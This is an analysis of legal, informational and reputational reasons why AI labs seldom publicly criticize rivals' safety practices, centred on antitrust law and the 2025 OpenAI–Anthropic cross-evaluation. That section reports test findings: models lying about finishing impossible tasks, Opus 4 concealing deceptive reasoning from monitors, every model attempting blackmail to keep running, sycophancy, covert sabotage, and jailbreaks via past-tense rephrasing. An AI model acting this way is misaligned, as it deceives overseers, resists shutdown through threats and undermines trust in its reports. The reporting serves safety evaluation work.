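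A few years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they could not escape antitrust liability merely because governments routinely adopted the code. Easterbrook distinguished both cases from *Schachar* because they "involved enforcement devices" and not just opinions. Alder would run a similar risk if its employees on a body that certified AI models designed a test mainly to fail Birch's models.

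Labs have much more freedom when they address the government. Under a doctrine that dates from a 1961 dispute between railroads and truckers, companies can generally petition Congress or a regulator together without breaking antitrust law, even if they aim to hurt a competitor. Alder and Cedar could therefore tell a Senate committee that Birch's testing is inadequate and ask for a law that would force Birch to improve it.

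### Criticism that comes with an offer

Section 1 requires an agreement, but Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, lets the FTC act against a company that only proposes one. Lawyers call such a proposal an invitation to collude, and it can be public. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, one of only two publishers of coupon inserts for US newspapers. Its chief executive had said on a conference call with stock analysts that Valassis would stop fighting for market share and raise its prices, but would return to the price war if its competitor did not respond in kind. The FTC did not allege that the competitor had accepted.

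A criticism of a rival could cross the same line if it proposed terms to that rival. "Birch released its model too early" is an opinion about a competitor, but adding "and we will delay ours if Birch delays its next one" could make it look like an offer to restrict output.

Anthropic has made a conditional statement of this kind without criticizing anyone. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, it said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead treats the essay as a policy proposal and worries about the agreement that might follow. An enforcer would probably find the statement harder to challenge than a signal about prices, because the essay also called for verification and public deliberation. But the statement is closer to an invitation to coordinate than anything labs have said about each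 other's test results.

### An agreement to say nothing

In the last version of the example, Alder, Birch and Cedar agree at an industry meeting not to criticize each other's safety practices in public. Their customers would lose information that could help them choose between products, and the labs would have less reason to compete on safety, even if the labs regard the agreement as good manners.

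The FTC has challenged rules in several professions that limit what members can say in advertising or about competitors. In 1979 it ruled that the American Medical Association had unlawfully restricted doctors' advertising, though it let the association keep rules against false and deceptive claims. In 2014 it brought a case against the National Association of Residential Property Managers, whose code of ethics barred members from criticizing other property managers or their business practices. The association agreed to drop the rule.

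Labs that wanted to defend a narrower agreement could point to a case the FTC brought against the California Dental Association, which had restricted what its members could say about prices and the quality of their work. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not condemn the rules after only a brief look, because patients have trouble checking such claims and the rules might prevent deception. The FTC later lost the case and dropped it. Customers have at least as much trouble checking claims about AI safety, so an agreement to make no safety claims without evidence might survive, though a total ban on criticism would be much harder to justify.

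None of this makes silence illegal. If each lab decides for itself not to criticize the others, there is no agreement, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior by competitors does not by itself prove one. A non-disparagement agreement between a lab and a departing employee raises different questions, because the two are not normally competitors. There is no public evidence that labs have agreed not to criticize each other, and the insults that Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged in 2026 suggest that those two had no such agreement.

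Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for why labs rarely criticize each other's safety practices in public. Under antitrust law, Altman was as free to criticize Anthropic's tests as to call its commercials dishonest. Executives may be more cautious than the law requires, particularly if their lawyers tell them not to discuss competitors' safety at all. Recent disputes have given lawyers some reason to give that advice.

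### The unsettled rules on cooperation

Most of the uncertainty is about how far labs may cooperate. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, with "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered research projects that had at least three independent competitors.

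The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), they argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policies and did not reflect later changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible replacements. Several research groups used the opportunity to ask for protection for AI safety work:

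- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wanted explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.
- The Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about standards and the coordination of safety tests.
- ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, proposed restoring the 20 percent threshold and applying the rule of reason to open, nondiscriminatory safety standards.

Felstead expects the old threshold to help little here, because the largest labs together are likely to exceed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on the revision in July. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. No replacement guidelines appear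 to have come out by early December 2026.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing or the exchange of incident reports if someone challenged them, and he does not argue that most safety cooperation is illegal. He worries that labs may not want to risk a challenge. An investigation or lawsuit can take years and cost a great deal even when the company wins, so a lab under commercial pressure may decide that the cooperation is not worth it.

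Felstead's evidence that this has happened is fairly thin. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer rules. Felstead also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their 2025 cross-lab evaluation, but a company has other reasons to keep an unreleased model from its main competitor. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

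According to Felstead's analysis of proposals for a coordinated pause, the antitrust risk depends heavily on what labs promise each other. If each lab decides for itself to pause when a model fails a safety test, there is little risk. If labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a per se illegal restriction on output. The risk is somewhere in between if each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, since one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

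Felstead surveys several reforms. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that many joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would need an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for risks from frontier models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also argues for legislation to protect work on AI security risks.

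Other reforms would not need Congress. The agencies could issue new guidelines, or a lab could ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which describes how the department would respond to a particular plan. But guidelines would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration could change them.

The debate drew much more attention on September 12, 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for labs to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman said OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption" to start giving the public more confidence.

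The administration was unsympathetic. Three days later, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He feared that regulation would protect existing companies from new competitors and that an exemption would make this worse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies' request as a "broad exemption", though Amodei had asked for much less in his essay. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

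On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the executives' statements of September 12 amounted to an agreement to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption.

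To win, the subscribers will have to show that the executives made commitments to each other and did not merely endorse the same idea, which may be difficult if the public statements are their only evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The suit could still make executives more careful about discussing safety and competitors together. However, public criticism of a rival would, if anything, help the defense, because it would suggest that the labs are still competing.

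In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which presents a panel of antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the case about the engineers, doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. The experts disagreed about what competitors may do together, but a lab needs no exemption or new guidance to criticize a rival on its own.

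### False advertising

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows a company to sue a competitor for false advertising. If Birch sued Alder over its announcement, it would have to prove that:

- Alder made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising or promotion;
- the statement deceived a substantial part of its audience, or was likely to;
- it was likely to influence what customers buy;
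- it concerned goods or services in interstate commerce; and
- it cost Birch sales or goodwill, or was likely to.

Birch would not have to prove that Alder knew the statement was false. An honest mistake in an advertisement can therefore be expensive, so a company's lawyers have good reason to ask for evidence before approving any sentence about a competitor.

The word "inadequate" is usually an opinion, whereas "Birch ran no bioweapons tests" is a checkable factual claim. This distinction protects experts less than it might seem to. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California let a software company sue a competitor, Malwarebytes, whose security program had labeled the company's products "malicious" and a "threat". The court reasoned that such words are closer to fact than opinion when they come from a security company. A judge might apply the same reasoning to an AI lab that calls a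 rival's model "unsafe".

An advertiser that says tests prove a claim takes a further risk, because a competitor can win a lawsuit by showing that the tests were not reliable enough to prove it. If Anthropic had put Amodei's remark about DeepSeek's bioweapons results in an advertisement, DeepSeek could have demanded to know how many questions Anthropic asked and how it scored the answers. But Amodei made the remark in an interview, which a court would be less likely to treat as advertising.

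To decide whether a statement is commercial speech, courts consider whether it looks like an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. For a Lanham Act claim, the speaker must also be trying to influence buyers, and the statement must reach a significant number of them. A page on Alder's website comparing its safeguards with Birch's for corporate customers would almost certainly qualify, while testimony to Congress would not. A court could decide either way on a company blog post. In 2002 California's highest court held, under the state's consumer laws, that Nike's public defense of working conditions at its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, even though it was part of a political controversy.

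Scientific papers have more protection. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a drug maker's suit over a journal article that favored a competitor's product. The court treated the article's conclusions as opinion because they concerned an unsettled scientific question and rested on data that nobody claimed was fabricated. A lab that wants to report a weakness in a rival's safeguards is therefore safest if it publishes its methods and data, which would also make the criticism more useful to readers.

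### Defamation and trade libel

Defamation law protects a company's reputation, and trade libel, also called product disparagement, protects its products. Both require a false statement of fact. A company suing for trade libel must usually also prove that the statement caused specific financial losses, such as a canceled contract.

Defamation law sets a higher standard for public figures, who must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Courts would probably treat OpenAI, Anthropic and their chief executives as public figures, at least in disputes about AI safety. In 1984 the loudspeaker maker Bose lost a Supreme Court case over a magazine review that misdescribed how its speakers sounded. Bose had not proved that the magazine knew the description was false when it published the review.

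In Samuel Marks's posts about Grok 4, for example, the word "reckless" was an opinion based on facts that readers could check, but his statement that xAI did not assess safety before release was a factual claim. Even if that claim was false, to win a lawsuit xAI would probably have had to prove that Marks knew it was false or seriously doubted it. He could have answered that he reasonably inferred the lack of testing from the absence of published results. There is no known lawsuit over his posts or Boaz Barak's.

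A lab that sued a critic for defamation might also have to expose its own safety practices. Truth is a defense, so the critic's lawyers could demand the lab's internal messages and its records of tests and release decisions. A lab with weak safety practices would have the most to lose from this and would also be the most likely target of criticism.

California also protects critics through its law against lawsuits that punish public participation. A defendant sued over speech on a public issue can seek early dismissal and recover legal fees. But the law excludes many factual statements that a seller makes to customers about its own or a competitor's products. A university researcher could therefore use it more easily than Alder's sales department could, and an Alder researcher posting from a personal account might be better protected than the company.

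These laws do not explain why executives accuse each other of dishonesty but say little about each other's safety tests, because it is much easier to prove that a competitor published no system card than that it lied.

### Before a stock offering

When a company is about to sell shares to the public, US securities law restricts publicity that could stir up demand before investors have the official prospectus. If the company breaks the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay the sale, and investors may be able to get their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google's shares went on sale, and the company had to add the interview to its prospectus.

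A company can still release the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers. An unusual attack on a competitor's safety practices would not clearly fit this exception, because investors could read it as a reason to prefer the attacker's shares. Investors can also sue over false statements in the prospectus, so a company needs good evidence if it claims there that it is safer than its competitors.

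The rules may have made Anthropic more cautious before its own offering, planned for November 2026, and companies usually remain cautious for several weeks after they list. But Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development only two months before the expected date, so the offering did not stop him from writing about safety. The restrictions on Anthropic also did not apply to Altman when he declined to judge its safety practices. The rules can hardly explain why labs said so little about close rivals in 2025.

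### Comparative advertising in the European Union

European law is stricter about advertisements that identify a competitor, even by implication. A 2006 EU directive allows such comparisons only if they are not misleading, objectively compare relevant, representative and verifiable features, and do not discredit or denigrate the competitor. Authorities can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims, whereas in the United States the company that sues normally has to prove they are false.

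German law is stricter. A company can be liable for spreading damaging factual claims about a competitor's business or products if it cannot prove them true. Marks's claim that xAI did not assess safety would have been risky in a German advertisement, because only xAI had the records that could show whether it was true. A complaint that xAI had published no system card would have been much safer.

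## How much do labs know about each other's safety work?

Labs know a good deal about how a rival's released models behave and what the rival has publicly promised, but little about what happens inside the company. This explains some of their silence. For example, nobody at OpenAI can responsibly say that Anthropic protects its model weights badly without having seen the protections. But ignorance does not explain why labs also say so little about late safety documents and abandoned pledges, or why OpenAI and Anthropic used mild language in 2025 after testing each other's models and finding real problems.

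### What a competitor can check

| Practice | What a rival can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results in a system card, or the lack of a card | Tests the company left out, and how hard its staff tried to find problems |
| Safeguards | Whether a released model refuses dangerous requests | How much misuse the company's monitoring catches |
| Commitments | The text of a safety framework and any changes to it | Whether staff follow it |
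| Security | Breaches the company discloses | How well it protects its model weights |
| Release decisions | The date and the official reasons | Who objected, and on what evidence |
| Internal use | Whatever the company chooses to report | What unreleased models may do, and who watches them |

A lab needs little more than an account to test how a rival's model behaves. In October 2025 Anthropic described a study in which researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. In July 2026 Anthropic published simulations that also covered models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The researchers looked for models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI or coached whistleblowers. They named the rival models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and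 Grok 4.3, and also tested several versions of Claude.

A model's behavior is only indirect evidence about its developer's safety work. Suppose Alder, the invented lab from earlier, finds that Birch's model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Alder cannot tell whether Birch never tested for this or found the problem and knowingly accepted the risk of releasing the model.

Much of the most important information about a lab's safety work stays inside the lab. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who had written a paper with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A competitor would struggle to establish this about a particular company. For example, until OpenAI published its technical account of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026, rivals had no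 obvious way of knowing that its staff had seen a warning and let the test continue, short of a leak or hiring someone who had been there.

But a lab can object that a rival discloses too little without having inside knowledge of the rival's work. It could say, for example, "Birch has not said how it monitors its internal models." Part of Boaz Barak's complaint about Grok 4 took this form. Altman's "I don't know" about Anthropic may have been honest, since whether a company develops AI safely depends heavily on practices that outsiders cannot see. He could still have said what Anthropic ought to disclose.

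### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The best evidence of what labs say when they do have information comes from a cross-lab evaluation, in which one developer tests another's models for safety with the other's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic carried one out in June and July 2025 and published their results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already available to the public. Anthropic left out another OpenAI model, o3-pro, which did not work with the API that suited its testing tools best, according to VentureBeat. (An API is the interface through which customers' software uses a model.)

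Each company relaxed some restrictions on its own models so that the other could test them. OpenAI (2025) described these as "model-external safeguards" that would have interfered with the tests. Such safeguards include filters that block a dangerous request before the model answers it. The models kept whatever they had learned in training about when to refuse.

OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

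- **Conflicting instructions.** A model should generally follow the developer who deploys it over a user who tries to override the developer. In one test the model had to keep a password secret, and both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. When users pressed models to break the developer's rules over several turns, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but a check by hand suggested that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. Claude's main weakness was a request rephrased as a question about the past.
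- **Hallucination**, or stating false information as fact. Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more false statements.
- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each to see whether models would misbehave and lie about it. In one, the model received an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

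In the scheming tests, when o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so explicitly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving, which made its intentions harder for monitors to detect.

Anthropic focused on how models behave in long, unusual conversations. A summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes automated agents built on Claude that generated thousands of simulated interactions. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Researchers also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a patient medical care.

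The most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons and plan terrorist attacks. These three models often complied after little more than a direct request. But o3 looked better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures, although it wrongly refused about 4 percent of requests in extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

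Both companies' models shared some failures. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity. Every model was also sometimes sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after first pushing back. Claude models succeeded more often at secretly sabotaging a task, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to the models' greater general skill at long tasks.

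### Serious findings in mild language

Neither company called the other's safety practices inadequate. Anthropic wrote that it was "not acutely concerned" about the worst kinds of misalignment in any of the models, and "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. At its most pointed, OpenAI recommended "specific attention" to Claude's hallucination results. It also used its post to advertise the improvements in GPT-5, released a few weeks earlier.

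Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei bluntly criticized DeepSeek's lack of safeguards against producing bioweapons information. Six months later, Anthropic reported much more gently that three OpenAI models would also help with bioweapons. One reason may be that OpenAI had agreed to the tests and was publishing its own findings about Claude on the same day.

But the two cases aren't equivalent. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models with some safeguards relaxed, so customers might have encountered filters that Anthropic did not. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's model can run it without such filters. Research reports also tend to be more cautious than podcasts. Still, Anthropic had much better evidence about OpenAI's models than most critics have about a competitor's, and that evidence did not lead to sharper criticism.

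Both companies had good reasons not to rank the models on these results. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better and was not trying to make an exact comparison. It had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and it had first found the prompts for its tests of conflicting instructions by attacking its own systems. Both choices could have made OpenAI's models look worse than Claude.

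Anthropic's methods also had weaknesses, some of which could have biased the results against OpenAI's models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations. It ran most of its tests on text-based software that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API, which may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests also involved writing the start of a model's reply for it, a feature OpenAI does not offer to outside users. Both labs used artificial scenarios, so the failure rates they measured are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves with real customers.

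The exercise also revealed little of what is normally hidden, and OpenAI and Anthropic learned more about each other's models than about each other's safety work. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI asks developers to give independent evaluators far more, such as access to a model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Even with that access, an evaluator would not learn how a company guards its weights or decides on a release.

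### Testing a rival under its terms of service

A lab that tests a rival's model without a special agreement does so as a customer, under the rival's terms. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. A safety test alone does neither, but a strict lawyer might object if the tester then used the results to improve its own model. A tester might also ask for weapons instructions to see whether the model refuses, and the rival may be unable to tell that tester from a customer who wants the instructions.

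In early August 2025, after the joint tests but before the results came out, news broke that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the alleged reason was that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic told Wired that it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that evaluating other companies' systems was normal in the industry.

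Accounts differ on how Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude related to the companies' joint tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic revoked the special access it had granted for the tests, though both companies said the tests were not the reason. Engadget described only a dispute over programmers' use of Claude. The tests had already ended, and Anthropic's statement to Wired suggests that the company wanted to separate safety research from commercial use.

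That distinction helps, but the company under test still decides who gets access and what counts as safety research. Alder might soften a harsh report on Birch's model for fear that Birch would close Alder's account. There is no sign that this happened in 2025. The fear would not apply to models like DeepSeek's R1, which Anthropic could download and run on its own computers. This may be one reason Amodei could speak so bluntly about R1, although Anthropic has since published unflattering comparisons that included closed models from OpenAI and Google.

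### A second exercise that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic presented the exercise as a beginning. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, argued that such collaboration mattered more now that AI was entering a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second joint exercise through July 2026. Anthropic kept testing rivals' models on its own and released Petri, a free automated testing tool that lets other researchers run similar checks.

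The two companies came close to agreeing on a successor. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had discussed one before that summer's security incidents. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, with no access to unreleased ones, and promised not to keep the other's data.

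The companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests several obstacles, including that tests could expose trade secrets and that a tester could use the answers for distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one). These concerns are real in general but seem weaker here, because the proposal covered only models the companies already sold to the public.

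Liability is a more convincing obstacle. Musk, who had suggested a similar idea at a conference, said that if a lab released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous." A written warning would help anyone who later sued the lab over harm the model caused. This might make private warnings hard to ignore, which favors cross-testing, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody send them.

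Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". As far as is publicly known, his endorsement did not revive the deal. The proposed terms would not have closed the main gap in the 2025 exercise, because neither company would have seen the other's models before release.

### What labs tell each other in private

Labs also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats to frontier AI systems, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member discovered a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, it could warn the others before attackers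 learned of it.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information through the Forum about attempts by Chinese competitors to distill their models. Their cooperation is unsurprising, since they shared a commercial interest as well as a security concern. The public learned about the problem mainly because companies disclosed it. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude, and had argued that copied models might lack safeguards.

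By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working together directly on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited cooperation among airlines as a precedent. A bill in Congress would protect some information sharing from antitrust claims. Claims Journal reported that the bill covered information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data.

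Very little of this reaches the public. The Forum publishes general guidance on topics like testing for dangerous capabilities, but not the warnings its members send each other. Readers therefore cannot tell whether one member has repeatedly warned another about the same weakness.

A new standards organization might change that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares the plan to FINRA, the private organization that oversees US stockbrokers. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the organization would set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments and accredit auditors. How much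 outsiders would learn depends on whether the incident reports become public. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to concern.

### Do private channels replace public criticism?

The pattern of public criticism is consistent with Frontier Model Forum members raising concerns with each other privately. The three clear cases concerned xAI and DeepSeek, and neither company was a member when its critics spoke. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were members, and their staff could raise a concern with each other without posting it on X.

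This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. xAI and DeepSeek had also left more obvious gaps. The Forum's agreement, as announced, covers sharing warnings but not judging other members' work, so a lab that thought a rival had released a model too early would have to tell it some other way. Barak explained why he had hesitated to criticize xAI but did not suggest that he would have preferred to raise the matter privately.

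Private channels probably make criticism harder for the people who know most. Suppose Alder learns through the Forum that Birch's monitoring missed an attack for weeks. If Alder publishes this, Birch will stop sharing, and other members may too. Even if Alder used only public evidence, Birch might suspect a breach of confidence. A lab without access to the channel can criticize more freely, but it knows less about its rivals' safety work.

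The private warning may still be the better choice at first, because Birch can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. Computer security researchers, who have faced the same problem, often report a flaw to the company responsible and publish the details after a set period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. The Forum does not appear to have announced a similar deadline for the information its members share.

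## Does criticizing a rival help or hurt the lab that does it?

Criticizing a rival's safety practices probably hurts a lab when the rival is similar and can retaliate. It may help when the rival is much weaker or the public sees it as a different kind of company. Most of the evidence comes from the car, chemical and painkiller industries, since nobody appears to have measured how criticizing a rival affects an AI lab. But the clearest criticisms so far have been of xAI and DeepSeek, which fits this conclusion.

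A lab that criticizes a rival might win customers who worry about safety, attract researchers who want to work somewhere careful, and gain the trust of politicians who are writing rules for the industry. But safety is harder to demonstrate than coding ability, because serious safety failures are rare. A critic can, however, show that its own model refuses dangerous questions that the rival's model answers. Politicians may also suspect the motives of a company that criticizes its competitors while asking for regulation.

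### When one company's trouble spreads

People who hear that one lab is careless may conclude that all of them are. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described an industry's shared public standing as a "reputation commons", a resource that any one company can damage for the rest. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that there is no commons if outsiders can judge each company separately. Often they can't, so they punish the whole industry. The US government, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not tell which of them had contributed to the dumps.

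Barnett and King studied 92 accidents in the US chemical industry between 1980 and 2000 and checked whether the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all, did worse than expected over the next five days. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, it lowered them by about 1.1 percent. The effect became negligible once the industry had started a joint safety program.

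If AI followed the same course, a major accident would make every lab more vulnerable to its rivals' later failures. A lab would then have more reason to distance itself from a careless competitor, but also more reason to keep the subject out of the news.

Volkswagen's cheating on US emissions tests, exposed in 2015, hurt other German carmakers even though they competed with Volkswagen for customers. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal reduced these carmakers' annual US sales by 34.6 percent and the value that buyers placed on their cars by an average of $2,057. In an earlier version, they estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to the other German carmakers, but far too few to make up for the damage to those carmakers' reputation.

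Companies can gain from a rival's trouble if they seem different from it. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis studied 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. They followed more than 1,000 car websites for 18 months, according to the University of Washington (2015), and found that a recall by one Japanese company led to more negative comments about the other two. These comments took an average of $7.3 million off an innocent company's market value over six days. But a Toyota recall reduced negative comments about Chrysler, an American brand, and temporarily raised its sales. Trouble at a dominant brand also hurt smaller brands more than trouble at a smaller brand hurt dominant ones. Borah advised companies hurt by a similar rival's recall to keep quiet and wait.

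Many carmakers seem to behave this way. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, studied how the makers of 62 competing models responded when Volkswagen recalled its New Sagitar in China in October 2014. On average, they cut their advertising by half. They spent 25 percent more on ads about price but 71 percent less on ads about quality, which might have invited an awkward comparison.

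Sales of models competing with Volkswagen's Sagitar rose by 35.3 percent after the recall, with smaller gains for those whose makers spent more on quality advertising. The estimate compares the weeks before and after the recall, so other changes at that time of year may explain some of the rise, though Fang and colleagues found consistent results for a second recall. Rivals could gain from the recall without mentioning it. The emissions scandal may have had a different effect because cheating by one carmaker makes buyers wonder who else cheats, while a defect in one model gives them little reason to doubt other companies' cars.

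AI companies may find it harder than carmakers to escape a rival's bad reputation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on mistakes by government algorithms and officials. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of home care. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the same kind of decision-maker in Kentucky was to make such mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

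That difference is only half a point, but people who worked in technology showed a similar one. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much alike, and the difference disappeared when they told participants that the algorithms had little in common. Well-known chatbots may seem less interchangeable than anonymous government software. Still, the result suggests that a lab that criticizes a rival should explain exactly how its own practices differ, or listeners may apply the criticism to both labs.

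### Attacks on a named competitor

Accidents and recalls make news whether or not a competitor mentions them, so they are an imperfect guide to what happens when a company chooses to attack a rival. Comparative advertising is a better guide. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) uses a record of more than 4,000 US television advertisements for painkillers from 2001 to 2005, including which brands attacked which. From each brand's spending and market share, it estimates how an additional dollar of advertising affected every brand's profits.

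Each dollar Advil spent attacking Tylenol cost Tylenol about $2, while each dollar Tylenol spent praising itself cost each of its competitors between 3 and 18 cents. Attacks were about half as effective as self-praise at improving the advertiser's own image, and much of the benefit went to brands that were not involved. When Aleve spent a dollar attacking Tylenol, for instance, Advil gained 33 cents.

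Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on such attacks and found that every brand's profits would rise, even though each brand gains individually by attacking. These figures come from a model that assumes brands already choose their advertising to maximize profit, so they cannot show whether the brands were right to attack.

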